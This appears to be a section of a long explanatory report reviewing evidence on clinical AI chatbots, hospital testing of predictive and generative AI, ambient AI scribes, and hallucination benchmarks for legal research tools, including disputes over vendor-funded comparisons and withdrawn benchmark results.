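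In response, the researchers tested newer models and replaced the single AI grader with a panel of three from different companies. They dropped their statistical comparison between clinical tools and general-purpose models as groups because it included only five products. Most importantly, they added 100 questions that clinicians had put to a private version of GPT at NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The researchers agreed with a reviewer that these ratings should be the main evidence.

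All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. But OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84 out of 4, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". No system produced significantly more harmful content or hallucinations than the others, so the rankings are poor evidence that OpenEvidence is less safe. Some of the gap may come from fluency, which makes any chatbot seem better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, made a similar point in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026).

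The paper came out on 12 June 2026. Palmer reports that three days later OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In less than two weeks the group had published *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which found the opposite. Physicians compared two anonymous answers at a time, and the main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

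| | Vishwanath and colleagues, final version | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the real questions | 100 sent to NYU Langone's GPT | 620 sent to OpenEvidence |
| Judges | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Chose the better of two answers |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | Win difference for accuracy of +25 points |
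| General-purpose models | 3.52 to 3.62 | −2 to −21 points |

Each type of system did better on questions clinicians had chosen to send to that type. Doctors may ask the two kinds of chatbot for different things. Eric Oermann, who led the NYU study, told Palmer that his hospital's doctors tended to write short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer.

The choice of questions can't fully explain the difference, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, where OpenEvidence had done badly before, and physicians still preferred its answers, by 14 points for accuracy. Bias among AI graders can't fully explain it either, because when Feng and colleagues had general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers, the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the studies, since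 Vishwanath and colleagues tested it in September 2025 and February 2026, and Feng and colleagues in June 2026.

Both studies relied on physicians' opinions of the answers, which trust cues can influence. In Feng's study, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5, which came last, gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 25 points among physicians who saw only the text and 36 among those who also saw the citations. Citations can help readers judge accuracy, but physicians typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which left little time to read the sources. OpenEvidence still led when its answer was the shorter one, so length does not account for its lead.

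### The dispute over conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. According to Spichak, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it declined. Oermann replied that the authors had disclosed their interests as the hospital and the journal require. The researchers submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it appeared, but it is unclear whether OpenEvidence had already declined their request by then. The first version of the paper disclosed that Oermann consulted for Google, whose model was one of those tested.

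The company's part in the rival study is much better documented. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.8% responded. About half of those who completed the survey had OpenEvidence accounts, and they preferred its answers more strongly: their win difference for accuracy was 34 points, compared with 23 for the others. The authors have no affiliation with the company, although Jena is also an author of the *JAMA* study. They fixed the analysis in advance, did it without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. Outsiders can therefore check the analysis, but they can't check whether the few physicians who responded were typical.

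The company has been inconsistent about benchmarks. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would give researchers access only case by case, and not for multiple-choice tests. Six weeks later, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, one of its models scored 100% on MedQA. The company had criticised this multiple-choice test when Vishwanath and colleagues used it.

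### Missed emergencies and severe errors

Other researchers have looked for dangerous advice instead of comparing answers. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave OpenEvidence 960 prompts based on 60 short case descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. OpenEvidence made a recommendation for 449 of the 480 prompts that had a clear correct answer, and 71.3% of those recommendations were right. It underestimated the urgency in 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in an earlier test with the same cases. OpenEvidence also recommended some form of care for 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home.

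OpenEvidence missed 25% of emergencies when the prompt described only symptoms and none when it included objective clinical data. This is encouraging for a tool that doctors use, since they can usually supply such data. Its low overall accuracy is mostly due to excessive caution, which wastes patients' time and money but is less dangerous than too little caution.

The most informative test is NOHARM, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM* and expanded in July 2026. Its 100 basic cases come from real requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. Physicians added 1,000 variants in which irrelevant details differ. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). An AI system then wrote a plan for the patient. It made a severe error if it recommended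 an action that all three physicians had rated severely harmful, or left out an action whose omission all three had rated severely harmful.

Four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. General-purpose models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%, and doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37%. The cases were difficult and the grader was strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it, so these rates don't measure how often patients are harmed. The rates are still a better basis for choosing a tool than the two comparisons of answers, because the questions didn't come from any chatbot's users and specialists set the criteria in advance.

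NOHARM therefore supports choosing a clinical tool over a general-purpose one. It doesn't support choosing OpenEvidence over the other three, since the differences among the four were not statistically significant. The scores may also overstate how well the products work when doctors use them. The researchers ran the main tests through APIs, and when they typed cases into the ordinary products by hand, the results were worse for every product they could compare. The manual tests came slightly earlier, so the products may have improved in between.

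Wu and colleagues needed the companies' permission to test these tools automatically. According to Palmer, several agreed only after the researchers released sample cases and code to show that the test was fair. UpToDate's chatbot does not appear in the results, so a doctor who wants to choose a tool by its safety has no score for it.

### Whether doctors notice AI's mistakes

Studies of medical images suggest that doctors miss many of an AI tool's errors, so a doctor's review may not make a mediocre tool safe. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

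Labelling advice as AI-generated may affect doctors' opinions of it more than their decisions. For *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI. Yet wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whether they thought it came from AI or a human.

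Doctors also make the opposite mistake and leave out good written advice from a chatbot. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the last two. They did better when they had access to AI, but still worse than leading AI models did alone. Many left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had adopted everything it suggested, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own.

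The scoring may explain some of this. Experienced doctors might not bother to write down routine advice or a follow-up appointment, and the grader would count these as omissions. They may also have had little interest in the tool. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and some physicians never used it. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that doctors simply trust AI too much. They can accept wrong suggestions about an image and disregard useful ones about a treatment plan, and their reliance doesn't closely follow the quality of the advice in either case.

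### Popularity as evidence of quality

OpenEvidence argues that doctors' use of its product is a test of performance. When physicians in the NOHARM study could use any resource, they chose OpenEvidence more often than all other AI chatbots combined, according to a company press release (OpenEvidence, 2026). The company calls such choices the most demanding measure of a clinical tool and claims that a physician can judge an AI system "within a handful of queries". Nadler told Palmer that doctors typically start with questions they can already answer and move on to others once they trust the tool.

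This is a sensible way to reject a very bad product, but a handful of questions is too few to find rare errors. Suppose a doctor tries five questions and recognises every severe error, and that these errors occur at the rates found in NOHARM. A tool that makes severe errors in 2.9% of cases would have an 86% chance of making none in the five answers. The chance would be 63% for a tool with an error rate of 8.9%, and 24% for the worst model tested, which had a rate of 24.6%. Doctors who use a tool for years see many more answers, but they rarely learn which were wrong. They also learn little from questions they can already answer about how the tool performs outside their own field, where they often use it.

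There are other good reasons to use OpenEvidence. It is free to clinicians because drug and medical-device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). It is also fast and cites its sources. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from it than from general-purpose models, partly because of its layout and references, though he thinks it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of the NOHARM researchers, uses it to look up information such as drug doses but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. Both seem to choose by experience and by task, which is reasonable even without a published trial.

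Cost and speed are good reasons to use a tool if a doctor would otherwise look nothing up. But they do not help a doctor choose between two tools that are both free and fast, and advertising gives the company a reason to value frequent use whether or not the answers are right. Citations are a stronger reason, because doctors can use them to check claims. The systematic review found that OpenEvidence avoided inventing references, unlike the chatbots in Li and Aral's experiment, whose fake links people trusted.

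But the same review found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate, and a doctor has to open the source to discover them. Citations help even less with omissions, which made up more than 80% of severe errors in NOHARM. A doctor could check every citation, find them all correct and still not know that the answer left out a test or treatment the patient needed.

Companies have begun to offer further reassurance. OpenEvidence now automatically grades the evidence behind each answer, and specialists at Doximity review a sample of answers. Doximity's reviewers could in principle notice omissions, but OpenEvidence's grades would not reveal them because they rate the strength of the cited studies.

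No study has yet shown whether patients do better when their doctors use these tools. Rodman told Spichak that nobody necessarily expects reference material to improve patients' outcomes. This is reasonable when a doctor looks up a dose, but about half the questions in the *JAMA* study concerned clinical decisions.

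## Do hospitals test AI before they use it?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report having tested at least some of it on their own patients' data, but it is less clear whether they test it before they start using it. The published results of the national surveys include no figures on testing of generative AI, which more hospitals now use.

The American Hospital Association runs these surveys each year. It writes to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology reply. Between 51% and 58% of nonfederal acute care hospitals responded each year from 2023 to 2025, and researchers weight the answers to represent the rest.

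### Testing from 2023 to 2025

Predictive models estimate risks, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A study by Nong and colleagues, summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), found that 65% of hospitals used them in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% tested their models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, such as more frequent false alarms for patients of one race. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, and that 82% of those hospitals tested them for accuracy and 74% for bias.

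The figures for 2023 and 2024 count different things, so the large rise between them may not reflect a real increase in testing. The 2024 figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models, while the 2023 figures are close to the share that tested all or most of them. The table shows these two groups separately. Its last four rows cover only hospitals that use predictive models.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
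|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models in the record system | 66% | 71% | 57% |
| Use generative AI in the record system | – | 31.5% | 61% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% | – |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% | – |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% | – |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% | – |

The share of hospitals that did any testing barely changed, but the share that tested most of their models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. A separate analysis of the same surveys, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025), found almost identical increases.

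*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the figures for 2025. The fall in predictive model use from 71% to 57% that year probably reflects changes in measurement rather than hospitals abandoning the models. The association had begun to ask separately about AI inside and outside the electronic record system, and Richwine and colleagues counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, whereas Chang and colleagues left them out. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI, whether inside or outside the record system. The 77% is not comparable with the 31.5% for 2024, which covers only generative AI inside the record system. The closest comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double the 2024 figure.

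The survey question about testing asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A hospital could answer "all" even if it tested every model a year after starting to use it, or if a larger hospital in the same group did the testing. The survey did not ask what the tests found or whether a bad result had led a hospital to drop a model. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether they had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they had tested them for bias.

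The improvement was also uneven. Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, the share that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, it went from 44% to 41%. Part of this gap may exist because a system's central team can test a model once and every hospital in the system can report it. But independent hospitals have no such team, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in what hospitals know about their models.

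The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists several reasons Nong and colleagues suggested for not testing: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires it. Skill seems to matter, since hospitals that built their own models tested more often than others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that used models to automate billing tested less often than those that used them to predict inpatients' risks. Billing was also the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 to 61% in 2024.

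### The Epic sepsis model

The well-known failure of Epic's model for predicting sepsis shows why hospitals need to test models on their own patients. Epic is the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, and hospitals had already adopted the model widely when Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts that the model performed far below its advertised level. When one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score only 63% of the time.

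A model can do well on the patients its developer tested it on and badly on a different population. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive AI in healthcare to such differences. Even an honest and careful test by the supplier may mislead a hospital whose patients are older or sicker, or whose staff record information differently. The sepsis result comes from a single test of an old model and is not evidence about the models Epic supplies now.

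### Do hospitals that test adopt more slowly?

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey to examine whether the hospitals that test most are slower to adopt new AI, as one might expect if hospitals took testing seriously. It classed hospitals that already had generative AI in their record system as early adopters, those that planned to have it within a year as fast followers, and the rest, including those that did not know, as delayed adopters.

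They also counted how many of three practices each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after introduction. The table covers only hospitals that used predictive models.

| Practices | Share of these hospitals | Early adopters | Fast followers | Delayed adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
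| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

About 80% of the hospitals with all three practices had adopted generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 48% of those with none, so the table doesn't support the idea that testing prevents adoption. But testing may not have caused the higher adoption, because hospitals with the staff to evaluate models probably also have the staff to install new ones.

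Early adoption was most common among hospitals with only one practice, a small group, rather than among the most careful hospitals, which had all three. Excluding delayed adopters, 78% of hospitals with one practice had already adopted, compared with 59% of those with none and half of those with all three. Everson and colleagues then compared early adopters with fast followers, adjusting for size, ownership, finances, record-system supplier and other characteristics. Hospitals with all three practices were still 12 percentage points less likely to be early adopters than hospitals with one.

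Everson and colleagues suggest that some of the fast followers are cautious hospitals that want more evidence before they buy. This is plausible, but the number of models each hospital has could produce the same pattern. A hospital with two models can easily test both in every way. A hospital with forty may manage only one kind of test for most of them, and it is also more likely to adopt the next kind of AI early.

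Ownership may also contribute to this result. For-profit hospitals reported more testing than any other ownership group, with 83% testing all or most models for accuracy. Only 6.5% of them were early adopters of generative AI, and 51% were fast followers. If one company owns dozens of hospitals and decides for all of them, its decision appears in the survey dozens of times. Adjusting for ownership reduces this problem, but a few companies' adoption timetables could still affect the result.

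The biggest limitation is that the testing figures cover predictive models, while the adoption figures cover generative AI. A hospital could test its sepsis alerts thoroughly and still install a tool that writes clinical notes without testing it. The hospitals also answered both questions at the same time, so the survey cannot show whether testing came before adoption. Hospitals in the first row may have done some testing, because those that tested only some of their models were counted as having no practice.

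### Why hospitals that use Epic adopt more AI

Which company supplies a hospital's record system strongly predicts whether the hospital uses AI. In 2024, 49% of hospitals with Epic were early adopters of generative AI, compared with 16% of those with Oracle and 14% of those with Meditech. In 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with Epic were 20 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI and 21 points more likely to use predictive AI. These differences remained after they controlled for size, location, ownership, finances and membership of a hospital system.

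Hospitals with higher operating margins are more likely to use AI. In 2025, the fifth of hospitals with the highest margins were 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to use generative AI. Among hospitals that all use Epic, Yang and Graetz found in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) that 68% of those in the top quarter for operating margin had adopted AI tools for writing notes, against 58% in the bottom quarter. Large and wealthy hospitals may be more likely to have both Epic and AI, which could help explain the link between the two. But Richwine and colleagues had already taken margins into account when they estimated the Epic effect, so wealth could explain it only through something they did not measure, such as the quality of a hospital's technical staff.

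The evidence suggests that hospitals buy AI from their record-system supplier more for easy integration than out of trust. They tend to choose that supplier when the task takes place inside the record. Among hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients through the record system's portal, 77% got it only from that supplier, as did 67% of those that used AI for discharge summaries. But 83% of hospitals that used chatbots to talk to patients got them only from other sources, as did 73% of those that used AI to read medical images. If hospitals chose their supplier mainly out of trust, they would have less reason to go elsewhere for chatbots.

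Trust in a known supplier may still contribute. Hospitals with Epic were 42 percentage points more likely than hospitals with other systems to get generative AI from their record-system supplier, and no more or less likely to get it from third parties. That could mean they trust Epic more, or only that Epic offers more AI. The note-writing tools that Yang and Graetz counted were third-party products from Epic's marketplace. Being listed there makes a product easier to connect, but buyers may also take the listing as an endorsement by Epic.

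None of these surveys measured how much hospitals trust their suppliers, so they cannot separate the effect of trust from that of convenience. They suggest that Epic's customers do not rely only on the company's claims. In 2024, 80% of them tested all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. But Epic's customers are more often large hospitals and part of hospital systems, which test more anyway, and they may have tested models from other suppliers. To measure the effect of trust, researchers could offer hospitals equally well-integrated products with and without a familiar name.

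A supplier with this much influence can quickly spread a good or a bad model. Everson and colleagues conclude that record-system suppliers' checks on their own AI matter more while many hospitals still cannot check it themselves.

### Ambient scribes and the evidence for them

Ambient scribes are AI tools that record a patient's visit and draft the doctor's notes. In 2025, 73% of US hospitals reported using AI for this purpose, more than for any other. That is high for such a new product, though the figure includes hospitals where only a few doctors use a scribe.

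Hospitals adopted scribes before they had much strong evidence about them. The association collected its answers between April and October 2025, before Lukac and colleagues published one of the first randomised trials, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), in late November. In its announcement, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, their own institution, UCLA Health, called the trial the "first rigorous evidence" for a technology already in use at thousands of facilities. Doctors also started using OpenEvidence before it had been tested in large comparisons.

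Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX Copilot's 1.7% reduction was not statistically significant. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the trial does not show that Nabla is better than DAX Copilot. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which would have diluted any benefit. Yang and Graetz list DAX Copilot among the three scribes that hospitals with Epic use most often, so its popularity evidently did not depend on a trial showing that it saves time.

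A larger study in 2026, by Rotenstein and colleagues, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US institutions. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, or 10% less, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. They also saw half a patient more each week, but the time they spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly. The study was not randomised, and it did not assess note quality or patient outcomes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026).

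Doctors may perceive larger time savings than computer logs show. In a trial at one medical group, reported in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors said that a scribe saved them hours each week outside clinic time. The logs showed that doctors spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour less in a five-day week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they measure different activities and the logs cover only the doctors who used the scribe most. Still, a hospital that relied on its doctors' estimates could expect a much larger gain than it would get.

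A hospital might also buy a scribe to reduce burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That study had no control group, but doctors in the randomised trial also reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload with a scribe. They knew they had one, which may have affected their answers. If doctors feel better because they can look at the patient instead of the screen, that is a real benefit to them even if they save little time, but patients also need the notes to be accurate.

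The evidence on accuracy is thinner. Doctors in the randomised trial reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors. The University of California, Davis, looked more closely before it introduced a scribe widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot there in 2024, in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. In 18% of these drafts, the scribe left out something the doctor would have included, and in 11.5% it invented something. In 19 drafts (5.3%), a doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

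At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. Doctors are supposed to correct errors before signing, but they left 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the supplier provided data unedited. If unedited drafts were as likely as others to contain such an error, about 60 drafts with one would have gone into patients' records unchanged. The true number is probably lower, since doctors have less reason to edit a good draft. But the doctors judged notes of their own visits from memory, so they may have missed some errors, particularly omissions.

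The pilot also shows that a local test of a scribe need not take much of doctors' time. Filling in the assessment form typically took a doctor 38 seconds, on top of reading the draft. Waiting years for a large trial may be unreasonable when a doctor can correct each draft and the hospital can stop using the product. Many hospitals could still check a scribe for two months, but it is unknown how many do.

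Testing makes little difference, however, if buyers give the results little weight. Ontario's government had scribes tested before it recommended 20 of them to doctors in 2024, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The province's auditor general later reviewed the results, which came from two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 scribes had made at least one error. Nine had invented information, 12 had recorded something incorrectly and 17 had missed important details.

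Two conversations are too few to estimate how often a scribe fails, and there were no reports of harm to patients. The government had still seen enough to justify more testing, but its scoring gave it little reason to ask for any. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a supplier's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

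## What leads lawyers and their clients to rely on legal AI?

Lay people are slightly more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on a lawyer's, at least when they aren't told who wrote it. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with a total of 288 people living in the UK and found this in two of them. They collected two short answers to each of 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from a lawyer who knew the field. The problems were inspired by questions people had asked online. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers of each kind and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

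In the first experiment, 100 people rated how willing they were to act on legal advice from a model and from lawyers. The half who were not told the source of each answer gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74, a medium-sized effect. The other half saw each answer labelled with its source and gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that was not significant. But the evidence that labels reduce the preference for the model's advice is weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.6. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled condition with 78 new people and found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. The preference therefore seems real but modest, and people were fairly willing to act on nearly everything they read.

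In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a model or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have identified the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most readers evidently could not reliably tell the two apart, so the preference in the first two experiments probably depended more on the text than on beliefs about its author.

It is unclear what people liked about the text. The model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, so length can't explain it. The model's language was also harder to read. It scored 72 on a readability scale, compared with 57 for the lawyers, and anything above 60 counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this by matching the complexity of the answers. They also point out that lawyers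 tend to hedge, while models often sound certain.

Nobody scored the advice for correctness, so the experiments cannot show that people preferred worse advice. Two of the published examples give some cause for concern. In one, a man received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model treated this as a real statute and explained what it prohibits, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket probably concerned the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. In the other, a council refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence. The model advised the homeowner to comply, while the lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs no permission.

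Outside experiments, many people have no lawyer's answer to compare with the AI's. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. It also cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may use a chatbot without trusting it much.

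### Research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Lawyers can check an AI system's answer against the law, but suppliers have told them they need not worry about some of its errors. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, are the two dominant legal research companies in the US. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Both companies' tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

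Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these claims between March and May 2024 in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that they could not choose questions the tools had already got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that differed between places or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

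An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

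All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. But Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly because it left questions unanswered or claims unsourced. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

LexisNexis's claim was true only in that its citations linked to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the tool's answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should check whether each source supports the statement it is cited for, under the law that applies in the relevant place and at the relevant time.

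The study counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement. This put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The questions were also not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so the rates may differ in practice. Most importantly, the study tested products from early 2024, and LexisNexis had released a new version before the paper appeared. People still quote the results as if they were current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) uses the present tense when it gives the rate for such systems as 17% to 33%.

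### Newer tests and missing suppliers

A newer test of the two big platforms covers only their automated surveys of the law in all 50 states. Westlaw promised "comprehensive reports" from these surveys, and LexisNexis promised to do in minutes what had taken weeks. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked both tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and LexisNexis's got 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

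Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. LexisNexis's tool missed 71% of the provisions, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. Westlaw's wrong "yes" answers waste a lawyer's time, but the lawyer can find them by reading the statutes the tool cites. The lawyer would have to redo the survey to find the provisions LexisNexis's tool missed.

The commercial tools' true scores are probably somewhat better. Afane and colleagues took the correct answers from a survey by US Department of Labor attorneys, but the survey had gaps. When they corrected for these, the accuracy of a research tool that some of them had helped develop rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

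Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has run broader tests with the suppliers' permission. Its first report, in February 2025, compared four legal products with lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The tools often matched or beat the lawyers, but Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* notes that the lawyers did better at editing contracts and researching company filings.

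The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, came out in October 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions from law firms without knowing the source of each answer. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The lawyers lost some points because they wrote shorter answers.

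The specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy on the questions they answered, the same as ChatGPT, and scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. A firm that pays for a specialist product may therefore get better citations, but it has little reason from this study to expect more accurate answers.

A firm also cannot use the report to choose between the best-known products, because Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing from it. Vals AI lets suppliers withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from most of the first study after Vals AI had written it up, and told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). At least one major supplier took part in the second study and then did not want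 its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

LexisNexis's explanation may be true, since these products change quickly. But a supplier could give the same explanation for withdrawing a bad result. Because suppliers can withdraw, the published scores are probably higher on average than the scores of all the products tested. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant in the second study is its customer.

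Suppliers use favourable test results in their marketing. Thomson Reuters cites the first study, in which its product CoCounsel did well, in its guide for buyers, *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*. The company has since built its own benchmark. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) presents this benchmark as closer to real legal work. It may be, but Thomson Reuters chose the tasks and decides what to publish.

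### Adoption by law firms

Almost all large law firms have adopted legal AI. *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used AI tools made for legal work in 2025. The firms reported this themselves and chose which questions to answer, so those without such tools may have skipped this one. A firm also counts as a user even if few of its lawyers open the product. Williams cites surveys across the profession in which 26% of legal professionals used generative AI in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier.

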